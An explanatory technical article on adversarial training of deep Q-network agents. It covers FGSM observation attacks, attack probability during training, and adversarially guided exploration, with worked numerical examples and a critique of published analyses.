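# Adversarial training of deep Q-networks with adversarially guided exploration

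## Deep Q-networks, exploration and adversarial perturbations

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward each available action is likely to bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by acting and collecting rewards instead of studying correct answers. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method on seven Atari video games. The network received little besides the pixels and the score, and it outperformed all previous learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

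Four years later, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that changes to the screen too faint for a person to notice can ruin such an agent's play. The natural response is adversarial training, which exposes the agent to such changes during learning. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) proposed a variant, adversarially guided exploration (AGE), which biases the agent's exploration towards the actions that would hurt it most. The effects of both methods depend heavily on which part of the learning procedure they alter.

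### How a Q-network learns

At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s'. For an Atari agent, the state is roughly the screen. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave the network the last four frames.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over a whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much less. The agent values a stream of rewards at

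r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps further off counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

The Q-value Q(s,a) is the estimated discounted sum of future reward after action a in state s. An agent that had the true Q-values would have nothing left to work out: the best policy (a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state) is to take whichever action has the highest one. The true values also obey the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to, averaged over the states it might lead to. Q-learning turns that identity into a learning rule. After a step it forms a target,

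y = r + γ max Q(s',a'),

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s', and moves Q(s,a) some way towards it. The gap y − Q(s,a) is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. If the step ended the episode there is no next state, and the target is just r.

Suppose an agent learning to balance a pole earns a reward of 1 for every step. In its current state, it estimates a Q-value of 9 for pushing left and 10 for pushing right. It pushes right and reaches a state where its estimates for the two actions are 11 and 4. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89, and the TD error is 1.89. If the Q-values were stored in a table, a step size of 0.1 would raise the entry for pushing right from 10 to 10.189. If the push had dropped the pole and ended the episode, the target would have been 1, the TD error −9, and the new entry 9.1.

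A table can't hold a row for every possible Atari screen, so a DQN uses a neural network instead. The network takes a state as input and outputs an estimated value, Q(s,a), for each action. Each update changes the network's weights by the step size times the TD error times the gradient of Q(s,a) with respect to those weights. All states share the weights, so correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others. This sharing lets a DQN handle screens it has never seen, but it also means that the estimates can be badly wrong in regions where the network has trained little, and an adversary can exploit those errors.

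The network supplies both the estimate and part of the target, so each update also changes the target for the next one. The usual fix is a target network, a second copy of the network that computes the max term. The 2013 algorithm had no separate copy, but a 2015 version added one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes the copy as taking the main network's weights every set number of steps and staying frozen in between. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same periodic copying and stresses that the target network never learns directly.

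Taking the maximum also tends to overestimate values, because the highest of several imperfect estimates is likely to be one that is too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculated this effect for a simple case in which all m actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly random between −1 and 1. The maximum is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is a third for two actions and about 0.89 for eighteen, the largest number of actions in the 2013 Atari experiments. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the main network to pick the best next action and the target network to estimate its value. It reduced the overestimates and raised scores on several Atari games, and some work on adversarial training uses it in place of the plain DQN.

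### Replay

Successive moments of a game look much alike, and a network that trains on them in order tends to get caught in a feedback loop. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if moving left currently looks best, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen, so the training data come from there and the estimates for everywhere else drift. A DQN therefore stores past transitions, each a record (s, a, r, s'), in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. The standard Atari set-up keeps the last million transitions and makes one update, on a batch of 32, for every four new steps, so each transition is used about eight times before it is overwritten. This matters for any study of interference during training, because the batches draw on the buffer's whole span and a change in the agent's circumstances takes a while to show in them.

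Uniform sampling treats a dull transition and a startling one alike. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced it with sampling that favours large TD errors, on the grounds that a large error marks a transition the network has yet to absorb. In their proportional version, transition i comes up with probability

P(i) = |δᵢ|^α / Σₖ |δₖ|^α,

where δᵢ is the TD error the network last computed for it. (They add a small constant to each |δᵢ| so that no transition drops out for good.) The exponent α sets how strongly size matters. At α = 0 sampling is uniform again, and at the 0.6 they settled on, a transition with a TD error of 2 comes up about six times as often as one with an error of 0.1, not twenty times. New transitions enter with the highest priority so that each gets at least one turn.

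"Prioritized Experience Replay" uses a toy task, Blind Cliffwalk, to show how much the choice of replayed transitions matters. The agent must make n correct choices in a row to reach the only reward, and one wrong choice ends the episode. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the one informative transition is hidden among many identical failures. Replaying well-chosen transitions cut the number of updates by orders of magnitude. On Atari, a DQN with prioritized replay beat one with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

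Replaying surprising transitions more often distorts the averages the network is supposed to learn, because rare outcomes then look common. Schaul and colleagues compensate by scaling down the updates from transitions that come up too often. The weight is proportional to (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer and P(i) is the probability of sampling transition i, and β reaches 1 only by the end of training. They also acknowledge that TD error can be a poor guide to what to replay when rewards are noisy. This weakness also matters in adversarial settings, since an adversary that manufactures surprising transitions may well get them replayed disproportionately often.

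### Why the reason for an action does not enter the target

The target r + γ max Q(s',a') depends on the reward, the next state and the network's own estimates, but not on why the agent took action a. The same transition therefore gives the same target whether the agent chose the action deliberately, chose it at random or took it because of an outside perturbation. This makes Q-learning off-policy, meaning that the agent learns the value of always choosing its best action while behaving in some other way. Replay depends on this, because most transitions in the buffer come from earlier versions of the network that would have acted differently.

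SARSA, a close on-policy relative of Q-learning, instead computes its target from the value of the action the agent actually takes next. In the pole-balancing example, the next state offered one action worth 11 and another worth 4. If the agent takes the worse one, SARSA's target for the earlier push is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, while Q-learning's is still 11.89. A SARSA agent that often takes bad actions therefore learns lower values for the states where it does so, whereas a Q-learning agent values those states as if it will act perfectly from the next step onwards.

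The agent's behaviour still affects what a DQN learns because it determines which transitions enter the replay buffer, and therefore which states and actions the network is trained on.

### Ways to explore

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another is better. The most common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there. In a task with two actions, half of the random picks are the preferred action anyway, so at ε = 0.1 the agent takes the other action on only one step in twenty. The random choice doesn't depend on the Q-values, so the agent is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a slightly worse one.

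Boltzmann exploration does take the values into account. It draws each action with probability

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/T),

the formula that machine learning calls a softmax. The temperature T controls how much a difference in value counts. Take two actions worth 10 and 9. At T = 1 the agent picks the better one 73% of the time, at T = 10 about 52% of the time, and at T = 0.1 practically always. Lowering T over the course of training thus plays much the same part as lowering ε. Behzadan and Hsu built AGE as a hybrid of the two schemes, with the preference turned round so that low Q-values attract exploration.

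*Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more recent approach, NoisyNet, which puts the randomness inside the network. It replaces each weight in the network's final, fully connected layers with μ + σ × noise, where the noise comes from a fixed distribution and training adjusts both μ and σ. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value according to the noisy network, with no ε. Because σ is learned, the noise can increase or decrease as training requires, without a hand-designed schedule.

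Fortunato and colleagues contrast noise in the network's weights with ε-greedy "dithering", in which each random action is independent of the one before. A single change to the weights can alter the agent's behaviour consistently over many steps, and differently in different states. The claim of consistency over many steps needs some qualification for DQN, because in their implementation the agent draws new noise before every action. The effect still depends on the state, because the noise changes the chosen action mostly where the highest Q-values are close together, and seldom where one action's value is far above the rest. Across 57 Atari games, the noisy version of DQN scored well above the ε-greedy one. These scores were measured without adversarial perturbations, though, and exploration that improves them need not make an agent hard to fool.

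### How a small change in the input reverses a choice

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the standard cheap recipe for fooling a neural network. It came out of work on image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues carried it over to reinforcement learning. Write x for the agent's observation, J for a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from its original answer, and b for the perturbation size, the most by which the adversary may change any one input. The perturbation is

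b × sign(∇ₓJ).

The method determines whether raising or lowering each input would increase the loss, then moves every input by the full b in that direction.

Applying this to a DQN takes one adjustment, because a DQN picks a single action and a tiny change in the input almost never alters which one. The gradient of that choice is therefore zero nearly everywhere and does not show how to change the input. Huang and colleagues instead pass the Q-values through a softmax at temperature 1 and measure how much probability the top action loses. They use the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

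A small example shows where the method gets its force. Let the observation be four numbers, x = (0.02, −0.10, 0.03, 0.12), and let the network's preference for pushing right over pushing left be a simple weighted sum:

Q(right) − Q(left) = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + 6·x₃ + 3·x₄.

For this observation the sum is 0.02 − 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.36, and the agent pushes right. With b = 0.05, the adversary's FGSM step lowers every input by 0.05, because all the weights are positive. The observation becomes (−0.03, −0.15, −0.02, 0.07), the sum becomes −0.03 − 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.21 = −0.24, and the agent pushes left.

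No single input could have done this, since the most influential of them shifts the sum by only 0.30. Random noise of the same size would probably have failed as well: of the sixteen ways to move each input up or down by 0.05, just three reverse the ranking. FGSM works because many small shifts all pull the same way, and the more inputs there are, the smaller each shift can be. An Atari DQN has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 of them. (A real network is not a weighted sum, but over short distances it often behaves enough like one.)

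Huang and colleagues tested the attack on four Atari games. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, a perturbation size of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. That is less than the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can represent, so saving the altered frame as such an image would erase the change. They also attacked agents trained with two other methods and found the DQNs more susceptible, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking may not be reliable, because the samples were small, with at most three trained agents per game and method and ten episodes per result. Agents trained with all three methods were vulnerable in every game.

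These attacks assume that the adversary knows the network's weights. An adversary without them can train its own agent on the same game, compute perturbations against that agent and apply them to the target. Huang and colleagues found these transferred perturbations weaker but still damaging in most games.

### What an adversary can touch, and what it aims for

Researchers have devised attacks on nearly every part of a reinforcement learner. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy among the targets. Two kinds of interference matter most when training DQNs.

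An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the true state. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) place the adversary between the game and the agent, where it can alter the pixels of a frame but not the score. In the example above, the pole hasn't moved and pushing right is still the better move, but the agent pushes left because it is responding to a false reading. A forced action is any action the adversary makes the agent take, for example through a successful observation attack or by overriding the agent's command on its way to the motors.

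Attacks on observations and attacks on actions may do the same damage in the world, but they produce different training data. An observation attack fills the buffer with false observations, so the network has a chance to learn that they call for the same action as the true ones. If the adversary instead overrides the network's chosen action, and the buffer records the action carried out, the network receives a true observation together with a harmful action and its consequences. It learns something about what follows a mistake but nothing about false observations. Theoretical work can blur this difference by assuming, as Behzadan and Hsu do in their analysis, that the adversary always finds a perturbation that produces the action it wants. A real observation attack must keep its perturbation within the limit b, and sometimes no perturbation within that limit produces the desired action.

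Attacks also differ in which action they aim for. An untargeted attack aims for any action other than the one the agent would have taken. A more demanding attack aims for the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value in that state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) define an attack by the second aim, and they object that FGSM as Huang and colleagues use it only makes the best action less likely. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, an untargeted attack may well switch the agent to the second action, which lowers the Q-value by only 0.1, while switching it to the worst action lowers the Q-value by 8.

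Pattanaik and colleagues change the loss accordingly, so that following the gradient raises the softmax probability of the worst action. They also describe a cruder method that needs no gradient. It tries several random perturbations, checks which action each would provoke, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. Both methods rely on the network's own Q-values to identify the worst action, so Pattanaik and colleagues assume a well-trained agent. Early in training, the lowest Q-value may belong to a good action that the agent has hardly tried, and an adversary that relies on Q-values could help the agent by provoking that action.

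### CartPole

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one small task, CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart along a track to balance a pole hinged on top. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the speed of the pole's tip, and can push the cart left or right. In Behzadan and Hsu's version, every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed, so the highest possible score is 500. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted return from the start of a perfect episode is about 99.

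CartPole needs little training. Behzadan and Hsu train for 100,000 steps with a buffer of 50,000 transitions and refresh the target network every 500 steps, whereas Mnih and colleagues needed ten million frames per game. But CartPole's simplicity limits what a result can establish. FGSM combines the effects of small changes across all inputs, and CartPole has only four inputs, compared with 28,224 pixels. CartPole also has only two actions, so any action other than the best is the worst, and an untargeted attack is no different from a worst-action attack. In the three-action case, the agent lost 0.1 under the former and 8 under the latter. An experiment on CartPole therefore cannot show that aiming at the worst action adds anything.

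Behzadan and Munir distinguish an agent's resilience, its ability to recover from an attack, from its robustness, its ability to keep performing during one. Training could improve either by showing the agent false observations, exposing it to the results of harmful actions, or changing the loss it minimises. Each method uses training steps that could have gone into learning the task, and may reduce the agent's clean reward, which is the reward it earns without interference. The question is which method makes a DQN more resilient or robust, and how many training steps and how much clean reward are lost as a result.

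## Adding an adversary to Q-learning and choosing how often it acts

Adversarial training keeps a DQN's usual cycle of acting, storing and replaying, but places an adversary between the environment and the network. At each step, with probability p (the attack probability), the adversary computes a perturbation no larger than b and shows the agent a perturbed state s̃ instead of the true state s. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s' based on the true state. The adversary may also perturb s', producing s̃'. The agent then stores a record of the step in the replay buffer.

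The programmer must still choose whether the agent acts on s̃ or s, whether the buffer stores s̃ or s, and whether the target uses s' or s̃'. Researchers have called several of these combinations "adversarial training", and the network learns different things from them.

### What one transition teaches under each choice

Take again the agent that prefers pushing right by 0.36 on the true reading s, and pushing left by 0.24 on s̃, the reading after the adversary has shifted each of the four inputs by 0.05. Suppose its estimates for left and right are 10.00 and 10.36 at s, and 10.12 and 9.88 at s̃. Pushing right is better because it leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10, whereas pushing left leads to a state whose two actions have values of 8 and 7. Suppose also that if the adversary shifts the inputs in this worse state, the network's estimates become 7.4 for the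 better action and 7.6 for the worse one. Each step earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99.

| Agent acts on | Action | State in the buffer | Next state in the target | Target | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | right | s | s' | 10.90 | +0.54 |
| s̃ | left | s | s' | 8.92 | −1.08 |
| s̃ | left | s̃ | s' | 8.92 | −1.20 |
| s | right | s̃ | s' | 10.90 | +1.02 |
| s̃ | left | s̃ | s̃' | 8.52 | −1.60 |

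The top row is ordinary Q-learning, and the adversary has no effect on it.

If the agent acts on s̃ but the buffer stores s, the network learns that pushing left from s is worse than it had estimated. With a table of values and a step size of 0.1, the estimate for left falls from 10.00 to 9.892, and the gap between the actions at s widens from 0.36 to 0.468. This may help a little, because the adversary's perturbation moves the gap by 0.60 and would not change the preferred action if the gap were wider than that. But a network can also widen the gap by using larger weights, which also increase the perturbation's effect, and it never trains on s̃. Since the target does not depend on why the agent took an action, this form of adversarial training amounts to an unusual way of exploring, which AGE exploits.

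Storing s̃ with the action it led to lets training correct the value estimates for that false reading. Three updates lower the value of left at s̃ from 10.12 to about 9.79, below the 9.88 for right, so this perturbation no longer makes the agent choose left. The adversary then needs a different perturbation, which it can find if it recomputes its perturbations from the current weights.

The programmer can also let the agent act on the true state s but store the false reading s̃ in the buffer. This pairs s̃ with the action suited to s, much as adversarial training of an image classifier pairs an altered picture with its correct label. Three updates again reverse the ranking at s̃. The agent keeps playing well, so the buffer doesn't fill up with failures. This method requires access to the true state, which the training program has in a simulator but an agent under a real attack lacks.

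The bottom row uses a false reading in the target as well. The target drops from 8.92 to 8.52 because of what the network happens to output on s̃'. Another perturbation might have raised it, so the drop is not evidence of trouble ahead. An agent that meets s̃' will take the action worth 7, so the accurate value of the push left is 1 + 0.99 × 7 = 7.93. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derive a Bellman equation for this value, with the agent's policy and the adversary both fixed, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their equation, the false reading determines the next action, and the true state determines what that action is worth. Like SARSA's target, and unlike Q-learning's, this value accounts for the mistake the agent is about to make. If the buffer holds many false readings, the estimates at s̃' will eventually reflect real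 consequences, and updates will carry these back to earlier states, but by then the agent will also have learned how to respond to s̃'.

### Descriptions and programs that differ

Later summaries do not always match the version a study used. In Behzadan and Munir's attack model, the agent has only perturbed observations to store, as in the bottom row of the table. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) summarises early work by Behzadan and Munir, and by Kos and Song, as putting adversarial frames into a DQN's replay buffer. But Kos and Song trained their agent with A3C, which learns from fresh experience and uses no replay buffer. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes Behzadan and Munir as periodically adding states crafted to maximise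 the TD error. But in the Breakout and Pong experiments, the perturbations aim to change the agent's action, and each observation has its own chance of being attacked.

The distinction also affects how to read a discouraging result from Zhang and colleagues. They argue that putting adversarial states into the replay buffer makes training unstable or adds little robustness against strong attacks. As a baseline, they trained DQNs with half of the frames under attack, at b = 1/255. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, this agent averaged 10.1 without interference, while an ordinary DQN scored 21. Both scored −21 under attack.

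However, the training script that accompanies their work, *train.py*, does not put adversarial states into the buffer. With the chosen probability, the agent acts on an attacked observation. The script then saves the true state, the action and the true next state, and the ordinary Q-learning loss uses only those. If the published baseline came from this version of the script, the network trained on the consequences of forced actions and never on a perturbed frame. Its failure would then say little about agents that do train on false readings. (The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, an extra term in the loss, does take perturbed inputs into account.)

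The script also counts how many perturbations change the agent's action. This count matters when comparing values of p, because an attack with p = 0.4 that succeeds 70% of the time forces an action on only 28% of steps.

### Training on worst-action attacks

Pattanaik and colleagues compute the gradient of their worst-action loss at the true observation and scale it to length one to get a direction for the perturbation. They then try several random distances along that direction and, as in their gradient-free method, use the target network to value each candidate's action in the true state. They limit the overall length of the perturbation, whereas b limits the change to any one input, so their perturbation sizes are not directly comparable with those in the Atari experiments. For example, changing each of CartPole's four inputs by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an overall length of 0.1.

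The checking seems to matter more than the gradient. Pattanaik and colleagues compared their attacks on CartPole and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The gradient attack with checks did the most damage, followed by random perturbations with checks. Both did more damage than Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack and a variant that took the same number of gradient steps but used the final point without checking it. With only two or four inputs, random guesses have a fair chance of finding a harmful perturbation. They would have a much smaller chance with the pixels of an Atari screen, so the ranking may not carry over.

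Zhang and colleagues found an error in the corresponding attack on agents with continuous actions. The attack differentiates the value estimate with the false observation in place of the true one, so the adversary may choose an observation that looks like a bad position but doesn't lead the agent to take a bad action. Evaluating the action in the true state made the attack more successful. The DQN version doesn't have this problem because its loss depends on the probability of a particular action.

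Pattanaik and colleagues start with an agent that already plays well, then continue training it while attacking every observation, so p = 1. The agent acts on the perturbed observation, the environment transitions from the true state, and they update the network with Double DQN. They don't specify in their pseudocode whether the update uses the true or the perturbed state. On CartPole, they trained the agent for 50,000 steps, then retrained it under attack for another 50,000. The ordinary agents in the comparison had the same number of steps.

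The retrained agents earned more reward across a wide range of cart masses and pole lengths, averaged over 100 episodes per setting and four random seeds. On Mountain Car, the gains appeared mostly where the engine had barely enough power for the hill. These tests measure robustness to changed physics. They include no perturbed observations, as Zhang and colleagues also point out. An adversary that keeps pushing an agent into bad positions gives it practice at recovering, which could well help with a heavier cart even if perturbed observations still fool the agent as easily as before.

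### Intermittent attacks on Breakout and Pong

An adversary does not have to act on every observation. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) perturbed only every tenth frame seen by a trained Pong agent, with b = 0.001, and found the attack rather ineffective. When they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, the attack worked as well as when they computed a new one for every frame, so the agent had evidently benefited from the clean frames in the first attack.

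Behzadan and Munir replaced the fixed interval with a probability p and applied the attack during training. They reasoned that a real adversary is unlikely to succeed in perturbing everything an agent sees. Their agents played Breakout and Pong, exploring with either ε-greedy or NoisyNet. The adversary had access to the network's current weights and used untargeted FGSM with b = 0.004, about one step of brightness in an 8-bit image. Attacks began when the agent was at or near its best average score, with p set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0.

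With p at 0.2 and 0.4, the score fell fairly steadily to a low point and then climbed back towards its old level. At 0.8 and 1.0, it did not recover during the experiments. This happened in both games and with both ways of exploring. Behzadan and Munir's code for these experiments, *rlattack dev*, has p as a command-line setting and gives sample runs of 200 million steps at 0.2 and 1.0, so others can in principle try the values in between.

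Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once the buffer holds enough perturbed transitions for random batches to represent the attack properly. This could explain why the score keeps falling at first, but not why the results differ with p, because perturbed transitions build up fastest at p = 1.0, where the agent never recovered. Something else must go wrong when attacks are frequent. Too few clean transitions may remain, or the agent may play so badly that it rarely reaches the situations it would need to learn from. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

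Behzadan and Munir then tested the agents after training. Without any interference, agents trained at p = 0.2 and 0.4 scored almost as well as the original agent, while those trained at 0.8 and 1.0 did far worse. This shows that frequent attacks had damaged what the agents learned. Low scores during training could not show this on their own, because they might simply reflect how often the adversary was interfering at the time.

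In a further test, the adversary applied FGSM perturbations of the same size to every observation. The adversarially trained agents performed better than agents with ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues read the Pong result as a rise from −21 to −5, which is still a losing score. Because the perturbations were the same kind and size as those used in training, the test doesn't show how the agents would perform against a different attack.

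The performance of ε-greedy agents fell less at p = 0.2 and 0.4 than that of NoisyNet agents, and they did better in every test under attack, but NoisyNet agents reached their turning point in fewer iterations. By Behzadan and Munir's definitions, ε-greedy was more robust and NoisyNet perhaps more resilient. They suggest, as a hypothesis still to be checked, that ε-greedy agents turned around more slowly and so experienced more perturbed observations and learned a policy that covered more of them. They don't report how many times they repeated training, and reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between runs, so I would not choose an exploration method on this evidence alone.

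### Where the limit of one half comes from

Behzadan and Hsu set out to explain this pattern with a formula for the expected TD error. Write V(s) for the highest Q-value in state s, and q for the share of stored transitions from s whose next state is perturbed. In this simplified notation, the expected TD error is

q[r + γV(s̃')] + (1 − q)[r + γV(s')] − V(s).

Without the adversary, q would be 0. The perturbed transitions therefore add a bias of

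qγ[V(s̃') − V(s')].

In the pole example, V(s') was 8 after the push left and V(s̃') was 7.6. With q = 0.4, the bias is therefore 0.4 × 0.99 × (−0.4), or about −0.16. Behzadan and Hsu also let the reward depend on the perturbed next state, although an observation attack does not change the reward.

For the effect of this bias to shrink during training, they require the probability of drawing a clean transition from s to increase with each iteration. They state that, for an untargeted adversary and uniform sampling from the buffer, this reduces to a different condition, that the probability of drawing a clean transition must exceed p in every state. They interpret this as p < 0.5 and note that it agrees with the results on Breakout and Pong.

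The last step doesn't follow, because the original requirement is about whether a probability is rising, not whether most transitions are clean. If attacks begin when the buffer is full of clean transitions, the clean share falls from 100% to about 1 − p and stays there. That share is the sum, over all states, of the probabilities of drawing a clean transition, so those probabilities can't all rise while the share falls or stays level. The requirement therefore fails for any constant p above zero, including the 0.2 and 0.4 at which agents recovered.

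The reduced condition also has a problem if taken literally. At p = 0.2, it requires every state to account for more than a fifth of all draws, which is possible for at most four states. Getting a threshold of one half requires comparing clean and perturbed transitions within each state, which gives 1 − p > p. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the formula gives no special role to a majority, since the bias grows in proportion to q with no change in behavior at 0.5.

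The share of clean transitions also depends on what counts as clean. A transition contains two observations, and if the adversary perturbs each one independently with probability p, both are clean with probability (1 − p)².

| p | Clean observations | Transitions with both observations clean | Recovery on Breakout and Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 64% | yes |
| 0.4 | 60% | 36% | yes |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | no run |
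| 0.8 | 20% | 4% | no |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | no |

The agents recovered at p = 0.4, where only 36% of the pairs are untouched. If recovery required a majority of transitions to be fully clean, the limit would be about p = 0.29. There were no runs between 0.4 and 0.8, so a limit of 0.45 or 0.75 would fit the results as well as 0.5 does.

In a simple special case, one half is the limit for p, the probability that the adversary acts. In this case, two equally common states call for opposite actions, and the adversary can make either look exactly like the other. An agent that trusts its observations acts correctly with probability 1 − p, while one that always takes the same action is correct half the time, so trusting the observations is the better strategy only if p is below 0.5. With four such states and four actions, a constant action would be correct a quarter of the time, and the limit would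 rise to 0.75. However, small perturbations of an Atari screen seldom make one situation identical to another, so a network might learn to respond correctly to altered frames however often they appear.

### The CartPole check and the replay buffer

Behzadan and Hsu tested their conclusion on CartPole with the same four values of p, again using untargeted attacks that began after the agent had reached its best performance. The agent recovered rather quickly at 0.2 and 0.4, but did not recover at 0.8 or 1.0 within the period they observed. This repeats the Atari pattern on a much simpler task, but they again tested no values between 0.4 and 0.8.

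At the two higher values, the score peaked a few times early on before it collapsed. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the peaks to clean transitions left in the buffer from before the attack. The buffer held 50,000 transitions, and the peaks disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began, when new transitions had replaced all the old ones.

During that changeover, p overstates the share of perturbed observations the network trains on. Counting one observation per transition, that share is p × t/50,000 after t steps. At p = 0.8, it reaches 40% after 25,000 steps, the level at which a run with p = 0.4 eventually settles, and passes 50% after 31,250 steps. The changeover would take longer with a larger buffer. If a test stopped early, an agent could therefore seem resilient because it was still training partly on clean experience.

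The calculation and the analysis behind the limit both assume uniform sampling, but the settings that Behzadan and Hsu list for their CartPole agent include prioritized replay. With the exponent of 0.6 that Schaul and colleagues used, perturbed transitions that make up 40% of the buffer would make up half of the draws if their TD errors were about twice as large as the clean ones, and about 60% if the errors were four times as large. The scaling of updates offsets part of this imbalance, but the share of perturbed transitions in a batch no longer follows simply from p.

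### Learning when every observation is perturbed

Other experiments show that training at p = 1 does not always fail. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked CartPole agents at every step of retraining, and the agents then performed better in tests without attacks. They measured performance after retraining, while Behzadan and Hsu tracked it during the attack, and the two studies may also have stored different states. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that adversarial training stops working when p is above one half.

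Kos and Song provide a more direct counterexample, although not with a DQN. They continued training an A3C Pong agent with FGSM perturbations on every frame until it played well again. Agents retrained at b = 0.001 or 0.005 could then withstand some levels of FGSM perturbation, including levels not used in retraining. The agent had no replay buffer, so its new transitions were not mixed with old clean ones.

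Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent would choose as they changed a single frame along two directions, one of them the direction of the FGSM perturbation. The map was fragmented into different actions before retraining and seemed even more fragmented afterwards. The agent's resilience apparently did not come from responding more smoothly to its input, although one frame is weak evidence. Kos and Song warn that the agent might remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

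Zhang and colleagues' results point the opposite way. They trained simulated robots with PPO, which like A3C adjusts a policy directly from recent experience. On the one-legged Hopper, the average clean reward was 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 after training with half of the steps under attack, and 6 with all of them under attack. The safe level of p seems to depend on the learning method, the task and the strength of the attack.

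The timing of attacks matters as well as their number. In a test on the trained Pong agent, Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when the agent's value estimate was above a threshold, which tended to happen when it was close to scoring. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which used 125. If every observation is attacked with the same probability, many of the perturbations come at moments when a mistake does little harm.

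## Choosing exploratory actions by how much harm they do

Behzadan and Hsu call attacking every observation with the same probability "blanket perturbation" and object that it wastes training steps.

Suppose a well-trained CartPole agent spends 95% of its steps with the pole nearly upright and 5% with the pole about to fall. The wrong push lowers the Q-value by 0.5 in the first case and by 90 in the second. If an adversary forces 100 wrong pushes spread evenly over those steps, the reductions add up to 47.5 for the 95 pushes made with the pole nearly upright and 450 for the other five, so 5% of the pushes do about 90% of the harm.

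AGE, their answer, makes an exploratory action more likely the more the agent expects to lose by taking it.

### The rule

AGE replaces the action choice in ε-greedy exploration. In each state s:

1. The network computes Q(s,a) for every action.
2. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above ε, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.
3. Otherwise, the program gives each action the weight exp((max Q − Q(s,a))/ε), where max Q is the highest Q-value in s. It divides each weight by the sum of the weights and draws an action with the resulting probabilities.

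The exploration rate ε therefore sets how often the agent explores and also serves as the temperature for sampling exploratory actions.

The rule is simpler than it looks, because the weight splits into two factors:

exp((max Q − Q(s,a))/ε) = exp(max Q/ε) × exp(−Q(s,a)/ε).

The first factor is the same for every action, so it cancels when the program divides by the sum. This leaves

P(a|s) = exp(−Q(s,a)/ε) / Σ exp(−Q(s,a')/ε),

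which is Boltzmann exploration with the sign of the Q-values reversed and the temperature set to ε.

Behzadan and Hsu's printed formula, exp(max Q − Q(s,a)/ε), is missing brackets around max Q − Q(s,a). Without them, the factor common to all actions is exp(max Q), which also cancels, so the probabilities are the same.

Both forms can fail numerically. With Q-values near 99 and ε at 0.02, the printed form computes exp(99 − 4,950), which rounds to zero for every action, so the program divides zero by zero. At the same ε, the bracketed form overflows double-precision arithmetic once the gap between two Q-values exceeds about 14. Using the lowest Q-value in place of the highest avoids both problems because the largest weight is then exactly 1.

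AGE closely resembles an older method, Max-Boltzmann exploration. Both take the best action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, Max-Boltzmann makes an ordinary Boltzmann draw, which favours high Q-values, while AGE's draw favours low ones and has no separate temperature. *Exploration Methods for Connectionist Q-learning in Bomberman* (Groot Kormelink, Drugan and Wiering, 2018) compares seven exploration methods, including Max-Boltzmann, on a maze game in which players try to blow each other up. Max-Boltzmann performed best overall, but the comparison measured points and wins without any adversary, so it is not evidence about robustness.

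### Worked examples

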